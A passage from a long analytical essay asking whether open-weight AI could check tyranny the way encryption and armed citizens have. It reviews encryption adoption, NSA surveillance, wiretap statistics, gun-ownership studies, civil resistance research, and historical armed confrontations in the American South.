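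Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming violations of the First and Second Amendments. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It found that the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to Defense Distributed, and it did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the states could not challenge that move in court. Commerce still requires a licence to post files that are ready to load into a printer.

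States can add their own restrictions. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer, and Defense Distributed has fought that law in federal courts in Texas and New Jersey. Years of litigation have put publishers at legal risk without removing the files from the internet. Weights that people had already downloaded would probably stay in circulation through a similar dispute. But a large developer with offices and shareholders would be much less willing than Defense Distributed to spend a decade in court over a new release.

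Gun-rights advocates would have difficulty arguing that the Second Amendment protects weights if the First does not. *Heller*, the 2008 handgun case, defined arms as weapons of offence or armour of defence, including things a person takes into their hands to strike another, and a language model does not easily fit that definition. Its owner could argue that a program for detecting intruders is a modern kind of armour, but the Supreme Court has never treated software as an arm. The government once listed encryption as a munition, but this doesn't help the argument much because an export list does not determine what the Constitution means. Calling a model a weapon would also make it easier for officials to justify regulating it as one.

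Some legislators have tried to create a right to compute by statute. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, lets state and local authorities restrict the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That is close to the strictest test in constitutional law. The act also requires safety plans for critical infrastructure that AI controls. It would be hard under the act for a Montana town to ban residents from running an open-weight model at home. Congress could still do so, as far as the act is concerned, because valid federal law overrides state law. The act also gives nobody a legal claim against a company that decides not to publish its weights.

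## How far encryption limited state surveillance

When the export rules ended in January 2000, companies became free to build strong encryption into almost anything they sold. But encryption is a precedent for open-weight AI as a check on tyranny only if it also limited surveillance, which depends on how many people used it and what governments could learn without breaking it. Encryption stopped governments from reading a large share of private messages, but mostly after companies turned it on for everyone. By then, governments could learn much of what they wanted in other ways.

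### Why few people encrypted their email

In the late 1990s, most people who tried PGP could not use it. Alma Whitten and J.D. Tygar tested version 5.0, which had a graphical interface, on twelve regular email users who could not explain public-key encryption. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five colleagues. The researchers supplied manuals and answered participants' emails as the colleagues.

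In the results, published in 1999, only four of the twelve participants succeeded. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so only they could read it, and only two of them corrected the mistake in time. Another participant created keys for all five colleagues himself. Three participants accidentally sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them believed the program had encrypted it automatically. A dissident who believed the same thing would write more freely than one who knew her email was unencrypted, and would be worse off as a result.

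Twelve people is a small sample, and practice would have helped them. But researchers got a similar result in 2015 with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside webmail. Nine of ten pairs failed to exchange an encrypted message, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine had got as far as exchanging keys. One participant said that in real life he would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

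Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, concluded that encryption would never catch on with consumers unless key handling became completely invisible.

### Encryption by default

Messaging apps made encryption automatic. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011, and in April 2016 WhatsApp turned it on for more than a billion people. The app creates the keys on each phone and fetches other people's public keys without asking the user to do anything. Cautious users can compare a code to check that nobody is impersonating a friend.

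Even Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's review of American surveillance, had not expected this. In July 2015, nine months before WhatsApp made its change, he told the Senate that he doubted end-to-end encryption would be widely adopted, because people who lost their keys would lose all their emails (Swire, 2015, *Testimony by Peter Swire*).

Encryption of web traffic also grew. HTTPS, the system behind the padlock symbol in a browser, hides the contents of a page from anyone watching the connection. It covered 58 per cent of the pages that Firefox users loaded in June 2017 and 81 per cent by February 2020. The website can still read everything sent to it, so HTTPS hides a search from the internet provider but not from the search engine.

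In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), Meredith Whittaker attributes much of this change to the 2013 scandal over American surveillance, after which technology companies worked to win back trust. Whittaker is the president of Signal, whose encryption method WhatsApp uses. She emphasises that companies kept the power to decide whom to protect. Her example is Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for helping her daughter end a pregnancy in 2022, after Meta gave police their unencrypted Facebook messages. Messenger offered end-to-end encryption only as an option at the time, and Meta began making it the default in December 2023.

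### What Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. The first was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Other documents described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained the emails and files of foreign targets from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Encrypting the connection to Google did not prevent this, because Google held the emails in readable form. Under another programme, MUSCULAR, the NSA and its British partner GCHQ copied data travelling over private cables between Google's data centres. Google then encrypted those links too.

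The NSA also attacked encryption itself through a programme called BULLRUN, which cost $250–300 million a year according to *Crypto Won't Save You Either* (Gutmann, 2016). Part of the work was getting companies to weaken their own products. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became an official American standard in 2006. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so a spy who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable.

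Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had done that. According to Whittaker, the NSA also allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability in software RSA sold. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In September 2013, the US standards agency, NIST, advised people to stop using the generator, and later withdrew it.

These methods let the NSA avoid breaking well-designed encryption directly. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had long said that attackers bypass cryptography rather than penetrate it, which Gutmann (2014) calls Shamir's law. But a leaked GCHQ presentation from 2010 suggests that encryption had been a serious obstacle. In it, GCHQ staff reported that the agencies could now exploit vast amounts of encrypted internet data that they had previously discarded. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules, quotes the presentation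 on his blog, cr.yp.to. If the presentation was accurate, encryption had made much of what the agencies collected useless to them until about ten years of expensive work made some of it usable.

### Metadata and purchased data

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its metadata, such as who sent it, to whom and when. Police can start with one known organiser, list everyone that person contacts, and so map a protest movement without reading any messages. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) quotes him to show how closely surveillance is linked to war.

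Swire called the period a "golden age of surveillance". He accepted that agencies had lost some abilities to encryption, but he thought they had gained far more from three things:

- location records, since most people carry a phone that a network has to track
- records of who knows whom
- databases that companies compile about people's lives

People sent more than six trillion text messages in 2010. Phone companies could give police the contents of most of them, and police could still learn who had sent the rest. Copies of messages also ended up in online backups that companies could open.

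James Comey, the FBI's director at the time, argued that encryption was making his agents "go dark". He and Swire were partly talking about different things. A location record can show that two organisers met, but not what they agreed to do. Swire's list is convincing evidence that police knew more about most people in 2015 than in 1995, but they would have known even more without encryption.

Cryptography can hide metadata as well. In 1981 David Chaum proposed the mix network, which sends each message through a series of relays.

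1. The sender wraps the message in several layers of encryption, one for each relay.
2. Each relay removes its own layer, which reveals only where to send the message next.
3. It waits until it has collected several messages, then sends them on in a different order.

A mix network passes messages through a series of relays, each of which removes a layer of encryption and holds messages back so that it can release them in a different order. An observer who sees messages going in and coming out cannot match them up, even if some of the relays are dishonest. Rogaway complains that academic cryptographers largely neglected the problem of hiding who is talking to whom. The Tor network uses similar layers but doesn't hold messages back. This makes it fast enough for browsing, but someone who watches both ends of a connection can match the traffic by timing. Signal takes the simpler approach of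 keeping very few records. When it received a subpoena in 2016, it could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected.

Governments can also buy information. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps sell location data to brokers, and US agencies have bought it from those brokers without a warrant. In a report released in June 2023, US intelligence officials acknowledged that commercially available data included sensitive information about nearly everyone. The NSA confirmed later that year that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. Encryption doesn't prevent these sales, because the app that collects the data also sells it.

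### Spyware on the phone

A message has to be readable on the sender's and recipient's phones, so a government that controls either phone doesn't need to break the encryption. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, gives them this control. Some versions infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything. The operator can then read messages, turn on the microphone and track the phone's location.

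In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. He had been exchanging WhatsApp messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed that October. NSO, which makes Pegasus, denies that its software was involved in the murder. WhatsApp's encryption worked as designed, but it could not protect either man's messages from spyware on Abdulaziz's phone.

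The same method would work against someone running an open-weight model at home. Spyware on her laptop could record every question and answer, even if neither crossed the internet.

Courts and companies have provided some protection. WhatsApp found in 2019 that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users, and it sued NSO. In October 2025 an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, although she cut the damages from about $167 million to $4 million.

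### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

American courts publish an annual count of the wiretaps judges authorise in criminal cases, and for years have also recorded how many ran into encryption. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*, a law firm's review, describes encryption as effectively a non-issue in 2010. The table combines state and federal figures, including those in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

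| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Officials could not decrypt | Undecrypted, as a share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20% |
| 2024 | about 2,290 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

In 2016 the wiretap figures seemed to refute Comey. The number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption had fallen from 22 to seven in a year, and The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used the count against the administration's warnings. In 2025 officials failed to decrypt 44 times as many wiretaps as in 2015, although the total number of wiretaps had fallen by more than half. They failed in 93 per cent of the cases where they encountered encryption. These failures made up 28 per cent of all wiretaps in 2025, but the true share is probably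 higher because prosecutors had sent no data on 329 wiretaps. Excluding those, it is about 35 per cent.

The wiretap counts also exclude interception for foreign intelligence, as U.S. Courts' *2024 Wiretap Report* (2025) notes, so they do not cover the programmes that Snowden disclosed. They also omit cases in which detectives never applied for a wiretap because they knew a suspect used Signal. Encryption may be one reason the total number of wiretaps has fallen 58 per cent since 2015, but the total also depends on how many drug cases agencies pursue. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025 after it cleared a backlog.

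An investigation can succeed even when encryption defeats a wiretap, because police may get the same messages from a seized phone, an online backup or an informant. Nobody has good figures on how often encryption makes investigations fail. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted in 2015 that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015). The FBI later said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 locked phones in a year, then conceded in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

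The wiretap reports are the best evidence that ordinary encryption withstands a wealthy government in practice. But half of the 2025 applications were mainly about drugs. The reports also describe police who need a judge's permission, whereas a dictator's police can beat a suspect until he unlocks his phone.

### Whittaker and Bernstein on the 1990s

Narayanan (2013) wrote in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* that victory in the export-control fight had done "miserably little to save privacy". He explained that encryption spread quickly in online shopping because the customer, the shop and the bank all want to keep the card number secret. Private messages are different, because a company that earns money from personal data has a reason to keep reading them.

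Narayanan thought only regulation could change those incentives, since public pressure was too weak. His articles came out just before Snowden's disclosures, and public pressure then led companies to encrypt much more. But he was right about advertising, and companies still collect location and browsing data on a huge scale. He also thought encryption was important under oppressive governments, where people used Tor to get around censorship. But he noted that Swedish law, rather than anonymity software, was the main protection for WikiLeaks, which published leaked government documents.

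Whittaker goes further and argues that the campaigners of the 1990s traded privacy for encryption. In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for the internet and put no limits on surveillance by companies. Two years later it gave up most of its control over encryption. Companies used encryption to protect payments while still collecting data about their customers, which the government could quietly request. Whittaker suspects that officials gave way on encryption because they expected this access, but admits she has no hard proof. She blames the campaigners for treating the state as the only threat and trusting the market.

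Bernstein replied to the talk in October 2024, objecting that it did not explain how keeping the export controls would have reduced corporate surveillance. Whittaker had said that online commerce could not have grown as it did without strong encryption. Bernstein pointed out that Amazon's revenue rose from $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when the controls still kept most encrypted web connections weak. Corporate surveillance was also older than online commerce. Credit agencies and marketing firms were compiling computer files on Americans in the 1960s, and telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. Bernstein also quoted a 1993 manifesto in which Eric Hughes, one of the campaigners, warned that neither governments nor corporations would grant people privacy out of kindness.

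Bernstein's argument about causes is stronger than Whittaker's. She doesn't show that strong encryption led to corporate surveillance, and companies could have built their databases without it. His reply doesn't refute her other claim, however. Everyone gained the right to use strong encryption in 2000, but most people's messages stayed readable for more than a decade because the companies that carried them did not encrypt them end to end.

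This weakens the case for treating encryption as a precedent for open-weight AI. The freedom to download a model may likewise protect only a determined minority, while everyone else sends their questions to a company. Encryption reached the majority because WhatsApp could add it without changing how the app worked, but an AI company cannot simply move a very large model onto its customers' phones.

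### From reading everyone to choosing targets

Defenders of encryption can accept nearly all of this and still claim a large success. They argue that encryption forces a government to choose whose phones to break into instead of reading everybody's messages. Zimmermann had hoped for something like this when he compared scanning everyone's email to driftnet fishing.

The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus $500,000 for installation. At $65,000 a phone, a government could not come close to watching a whole country. The 1,400 people attacked through WhatsApp in 2019 were about one in a million of its users. Each attack also risks exposing the spyware, and a researcher who finds it can help Apple or Google fix the flaw it used. Comey himself told the Senate that "we cannot break strong encryption", according to The National Law Review's *Senate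 panel debates law enforcement access to encrypted communications*.

Encryption limits a tyrant's ability to discover unknown opponents by searching everyone's conversations, but it gives much less protection to opponents the government has already identified. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members and twenty organisers. The government could identify the organisers from metadata, which it can still collect in bulk. At 2016 spyware prices, it could then infect all twenty organisers' phones for $1.8 million, and their messages would reveal much of what the other members were doing.

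In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took files that exposed the bureau's spying on political dissent. Rogaway believes that under today's surveillance the police would have arrested them promptly, and that they would never have dared to try. Nobody can test that, but phone location records and street cameras would make such a burglary much riskier today, even if the burglars encrypted their messages.

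Rogaway nonetheless thinks that encryption tends to favour ordinary people, because it is inexpensive, easy to share and effective even against a state. He adds that the system in which it is used can reverse this. A film company can use encryption to lock a film inside a customer's own player, and a government can add key escrow.

### Pressure on encrypted services

Most people now get encryption from a few companies, which governments can pressure. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by an optional feature that encrypts online backups end to end. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the next month rather than build a way in. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. In the United States, Nevada's attorney general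 asked a court in February 2024 to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption to children. The court declined to issue an immediate order.

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have required messaging services to search private messages for images of child abuse. An encrypted service could do this only by having each phone check messages before encrypting them. A government that could change the list of forbidden material could once again search everyone's messages, without buying spyware. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026.

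Authoritarian governments have blocked encrypted messaging apps. China and Iran both blocked Signal in 2021. Russia blocked it in August 2024 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later. From September 2025 it required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger that lacks end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp said in February 2026 that Russia had tried to block it completely. People can often get around a block, but a messenger is of little use to them once their contacts have stopped using it.

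### The cryptographic discoveries of November 2026

Encryption's protection also depends on nobody finding a faster way to break it. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break RSA and most other public-key methods in wide use. Nobody is known to have built one, but intelligence agencies can store encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later.

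In 2024 NIST published standards for replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Breaking them means solving a large system of equations with small random errors added. The equations follow a repeating pattern, which makes the keys smaller but gives an attacker something to exploit. Mathematicians call the underlying objects structured lattices. Systems based on unstructured lattices, which lack this pattern, are less efficient.

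On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices that it had found using unreleased AI models. The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some structured lattices. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared on the same day as the results. They found that at the key sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The discovery matters because longer keys would add much less security against a quantum computer than experts had believed. The cryptographers expected someone to improve the attack soon. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured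 lattices.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company saw no risk to today's security. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods, choose the highest security level they could, and combine methods based on different mathematics. Signal and iMessage each already combine a lattice method with an older one, so an attacker has to break both.

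In a second warning that week, the NSA and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI urged a fast move to quantum-resistant encryption (Chowdhary, *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, 2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had prompted the American appeal. The agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work. US officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

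Engineers can replace a weakened encryption method only if they know about the weakness, and the replacement does not protect messages that a government has already stored. Anthropic published its results, but an intelligence agency whose own AI found a practical attack would have good reason to keep it secret. If it did, dissidents would go on trusting encryption that no longer protected them.

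## How far armed citizens limited governments

Although American courts count the wiretaps that encryption defeats, nobody can count the acts of oppression that governments never attempted because their citizens had guns. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence, such as whether countries with more guns are freer and whether armed movements do better against governments than unarmed ones. Historians have also studied times when citizens used guns against officials, or when officials took the guns away.

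### Guns and freedom across countries

In 2017 civilians owned about 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms, according to *Global Firearms Holdings* by the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. Armies had 133 million and police forces 23 million, so civilians had more than five guns for every one held by a state. The NZ Herald reported that Americans owned 393 million, which is more than one per person.

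If guns protect freedom, countries with more guns should tend to be freer. *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (2008), by the gun-rights scholar David Kopel with Moody and Nemerov, tested this in 59 countries. It sorted them into four groups by gun ownership and averaged each group's Freedom House ratings for political rights and civil liberties and its Transparency International ratings for corruption.

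| Group | Guns per 1,000 people | Political and civil freedom (1 is best, 7 worst) | Freedom from corruption (10 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most guns | 388 | 1.93 | 7.09 |
| Second | 145 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Third | 81 | 2.53 | 4.75 |
| Fewest guns | 24 | 2.32 | 4.31 |

Kopel and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by gun ownership. The group with the most guns was the freest on average, but among the other three, freedom rose as gun ownership fell. The top group included Finland and Switzerland along with Saudi Arabia and Angola, and the bottom group included Japan and the Netherlands. The study found statistically significant links between gun ownership and low corruption, economic freedom and wealth. It found no significant link with political rights and civil liberties, which matters most to the argument that armed citizens limit governments. When the United States was left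 out, the link with wealth was no longer significant and the one with economic freedom became weak.

They also explain how freedom could lead to gun ownership, rather than result from it. People in rich countries can afford more of everything, including hunting rifles. Germany has strict gun laws but ranks eleventh of the 59 in ownership, perhaps because applicants there can get a licence without bribing the police. Lee adds in *Rule of Law and Gun Ownership* that reliable courts could raise ownership by making people richer, with more property to defend, or lower it by making the police better at defending that property.

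The political scientist Tom Pepinsky used more countries and accounted for wealth and democracy in *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification* (2012). He was answering his friend Matt Glassman, who had made a good case for the deterrent effect of guns. Glassman pointed out that dictators can't put tanks everywhere. In videos from Iran, one or two thugs with clubs beat a man outside his house, and Glassman thought they would not dare to do this in a country where most households might have a gun.

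Pepinsky compared countries' gun ownership with their scores for political terror, which means state abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The scores use a five-point scale where 5 is best. In scores based on US State Department reports for 167 countries, a country with twice as many guns per person as another scored about 0.17 points better on average. The difference disappeared once he compared countries with similar incomes and the same type of government. The same happened with scores based on Amnesty International's reports and with Freedom House's ratings for civil liberties. Pepinsky concluded that the United States is relatively free from state terror because it is a rich democracy.

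Glassman replied that gun ownership might help keep a country democratic. If so, comparing democracies only with each other would hide the benefit. Pepinsky accepted that his figures could not rule this out. Dictators may also restrict guns because they are already oppressing people, and some feature of a country's culture could affect both its gun laws and its politics. Pepinsky still thought the results made the protective effect less likely, since many countries with few guns are at least as free as the United States.

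All these comparisons rely on poor counts of guns. In Serbia, survey answers implied a national total of 750,000, but the police had registered more than a million, and the best estimate was two million. The counts have improved since 2008, but Karp (2018), in *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers*, cautions that they "can only approximate reality". A later comparison by ThinkProgress, a left-leaning American news site, found no correlation between gun ownership and democracy, but it has the same problems with cause and effect.

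Following countries whose gun laws changed would be more informative. Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996, and Britain banned most handguns in 1997. Both still had Freedom House's best possible score in 2006, according to the tables in Kopel and colleagues' article. A stable democracy can evidently restrict guns without becoming a tyranny within ten years. But no leader tried to seize power in either country during that time, so these cases don't show whether armed citizens would have stopped one.

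### Armed and unarmed campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), found that people who used weapons against a government succeeded less often than those who did not. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

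The researchers took the violent campaigns mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They collected the nonviolent ones from books and articles, then asked experts to check the list and suggest any that were missing. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was mainly or entirely without violence. A campaign succeeded if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to that result. They put partial victories, such as limited self-rule, in a separate category.

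Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the difference to who takes part and how the regime's own people react. Old people, timid people and people with children to look after can join a strike or boycott, but few people will join a guerrilla band. A large movement includes friends and relatives of soldiers and officials. Shooting unarmed people disgusts some of the government's own supporters, and soldiers can change sides without fearing that the protesters will kill them. The study estimates that large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. This explanation depends on the regime needing people who can refuse orders, and it would need fewer of them if machines did their work.

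The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence on overall success rates. Security forces defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. But when the researchers tested all the campaigns together, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defections. They suggest that civil servants and other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as happened in much of Eastern Europe in 1989.

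Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the work into a book with the same title. In its data, the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. An article in Convergence, a left-wing American magazine, argues that nonviolent campaigns' advantage in the data comes from their size, and warns that many of the participation figures are guesswork. The first point fits the book's own explanation and suggests that an open-weight model might help a resistance movement most with recruiting and organising, which have little to do with the comparison to guns.

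### Disputes about the success rates

Several critics think the study's categories are too simple. In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns involved riots, in which people without guns threw stones and petrol bombs. During Egypt's uprising in January 2011, crowds burned police stations across the country without needing guns, and the police withdrew from the streets.

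Other movements had armed wings. Stephan and Chenoweth give the example of the African National Congress, which used both strikes and sabotage against white rule in South Africa, and they admit that calling such a campaign either violent or nonviolent simplifies it. Someone who thinks armed citizens limit governments could say that the threat of worse violence made the government more willing to negotiate with moderates. In a 2015 study, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that armed groups alongside a nonviolent campaign had no consistent effect on its success. They concluded that these groups were seldom the reason a campaign won, and that campaigns often won despite them.

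The list may also leave out failures. If police arrest ten organisers before their first march, historians may never hear of the campaign. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, compares this to a man searching for his keys under a street lamp because that is where he can see. Small rebellions can vanish from the record too, but the 1,000-death rule limits the violent list to wars that were already serious.

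In a re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reported that the book had misreported some of its results and that reasonable changes to the statistical models removed much of the nonviolent advantage. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for believing that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but also no evidence that nonviolence backfires. In August 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan defended their findings in a paper whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong" (listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*).

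Whichever side is right about the models, violent and nonviolent campaigns are hard to compare. People often take up arms after a regime has shot protesters, so violent campaigns may face harsher governments from the start. The advantage of nonviolence also varies between groups. Borbáth and Dollbaum describe research by Manekin and Mitts, who found that nonviolent campaigns by excluded ethnic minorities succeed less often than those by other groups.

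Nonviolent and violent revolutions have both been failing more often. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from 65 per cent in the 1990s, and that the success rate of violent ones had fallen to 8 per cent. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have lost.

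Even in the original figures, about a quarter of the violent campaigns won, so the figures do not show that arms are useless. But these campaigns were organised wars, often with outside help, which is quite different from a population deterring its government by keeping guns at home. Against governments that used force, campaigns with open support from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed as those without it.

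### Athens, Tennessee, 1946

American gun-rights advocates often cite a battle in Athens, a small town in McMinn County, Tennessee. A political machine led by Paul Cantrell had controlled the county for ten years. Its deputies earned a fee for each arrest, so they stopped travellers and jailed them for drunkenness. Residents also accused the machine of stealing elections, and had complained to the federal government several times without result.

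About 3,000 men from the county came home from the Second World War, and some of them ran their own candidates in the election on 1 August 1946. Cantrell's side brought in some 200 armed deputies. One of them shot a Black voter, Tom Gillespie, in the back, and in the evening deputies took ballot boxes to the jail to count the votes in private. The veterans collected rifles, many of them from the local National Guard armoury, and fired on the jail for several hours. The deputies surrendered after the veterans threw dynamite. Several people were wounded, but nobody died. The veterans' candidate for sheriff, Knox Henry, took office, and the new officials abolished the arrest fees.

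In this case, armed citizens did stop officials from stealing an election. The veterans had military training, and they knew and trusted one another. Many of their guns belonged to the state, which weakens the battle as evidence for keeping guns at home. They faced only a county sheriff's men. The governor did not send troops to put the machine back in power, and a court could still recognise the winners of the vote. Had Tennessee or Washington backed Cantrell, a few hundred men with rifles could hardly have held the town.

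### The Deacons for Defense

The civil rights movement is not among the 323 campaigns, because it did not try to overthrow a regime. Its marches and sit-ins were nonviolent, but many activists kept guns at home, and some Black Southerners formed armed groups to protect the activists. Kopel and colleagues cite the movement as an example of guns promoting freedom locally, and mention that Condoleezza Rice's father carried a shotgun on a neighbourhood patrol.

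The best-known group was the Deacons for Defense and Justice, which began in Jonesboro, Louisiana, in 1964. A Ku Klux Klan convoy had driven through the Black part of town behind a police car, so residents could see that the police would not protect them. Most Deacons were working men, and many had served in the army. They patrolled at night with rifles and two-way radios, and escorted civil rights workers along dangerous roads.

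In early 1965 the Deacons for Defense formed a chapter in Bogalusa, a paper-mill town with a large and violent Klan. That July a white crowd attacked a march, and a Deacon named Henry Austin shot and wounded one of the attackers. Within days a federal judge, ruling in a suit local activists had already filed, ordered the town's police to protect the marchers. The Justice Department sued the Klan and the police, and in December the court barred the Klan from interfering with people's civil rights.

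The historian Lance Hill gives the Deacons much of the credit, arguing that the prospect of open fighting forced the federal government to act. This is plausible, because it had let the violence go on for months before the shooting. Guns also had a direct effect, since Klansmen who shot into houses at night became more careful when somebody might shoot back. This is close to what Glassman described, except that the attackers were mostly private citizens whom the police tolerated. The Deacons could not have made the town obey the law by themselves, but they gained time and attention, and then the more powerful federal government took their side.

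### Colfax and Wilmington

Armed citizens had earlier done the most to destroy elected government in the South. After the Civil War, Black men in Louisiana voted and won office as Republicans. Republicans and their opponents both claimed to have won the state election of 1872, and in the spring of 1873 Republicans occupied the courthouse at Colfax, in Grant Parish. Most of the defenders were Black farmers and former soldiers. They dug trenches, but many had only shotguns, and ammunition was short.

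On 13 April about 150 white men attacked the courthouse with rifles and a small cannon. Their leader was Christopher Columbus Nash, a former Confederate officer who claimed to be the rightful sheriff. They set fire to the building, shot men who came out to surrender and killed dozens of prisoners that night. About 60 to 150 Black men and three white men died. Federal prosecutors won convictions against only three of the attackers, and the Supreme Court threw those out in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876). It ruled, among other things, that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government, which meant the amendment gave the victims no protection against a private army.

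White paramilitary groups then spread through the state. In September 1874 several thousand members of the White League defeated the state's police and militia in New Orleans and held the city for three days, until federal troops arrived. Republican rule in Louisiana ended in 1877, when the federal government stopped using troops to defend it.

Wilmington was the largest city in North Carolina in 1898, and most of its people were Black. An alliance of Black Republicans and white Populists had elected a city government with officials of both races. The Democrats organised gangs called Red Shirts to frighten voters. Businessmen bought a rapid-fire gun, and local dealers refused to sell weapons to Black customers. On 10 November, two days after a state election, a white mob led by Alfred Moore Waddell burned the office of a Black newspaper. Armed men, including state militia units, then killed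 Black residents in the streets. Estimates of the number killed range from fourteen to more than sixty. The mob made the mayor and aldermen resign, Waddell was mayor by the evening, and President William McKinley took no action.

A gun-rights advocate can fairly say that Black citizens in both places needed more guns, and that the Wilmington dealers' refusal shows why an oppressed group should not depend on its enemies for them. But the attackers also thought of themselves as citizens resisting a tyrannical government. Hamilton had worried that citizens would be too disorganised to resist usurpers, but in Wilmington the usurpers were themselves organised citizens. Private arms helped whichever group was richer and better organised, and that group used them to overthrow the government rather than restrain it.

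These cases are also a problem for the comparison with open weights. A model that can help dissidents organise can also help a private militia, which may have more money to spend on running it.

### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Iraq is a common counterexample to the claim that armed people cannot be tyrannised. Guns were common in Iraqi homes under Saddam Hussein, and reporters found gun shops open in Baghdad shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Kopel and colleagues list Iraq with 39 guns per 100 people, which would put it in their top group for gun ownership, and a Freedom House rating of "not free". They left it out of the 59 countries they compared because it lacked other ratings. The freedom rating is also for 2006, after Saddam had fallen and Iraqis had looted huge stores of army weapons. Nobody has a reliable count of guns in Iraq during his rule.

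The 1991 uprising in Iraq is better evidence than the count. That March, after American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait, retreating soldiers started a revolt in Basra. It spread through the Shia south and the Kurdish north, and within weeks rebels held parts of 14 of the country's 18 provinces. They had household guns, weapons captured from barracks and many army defectors.

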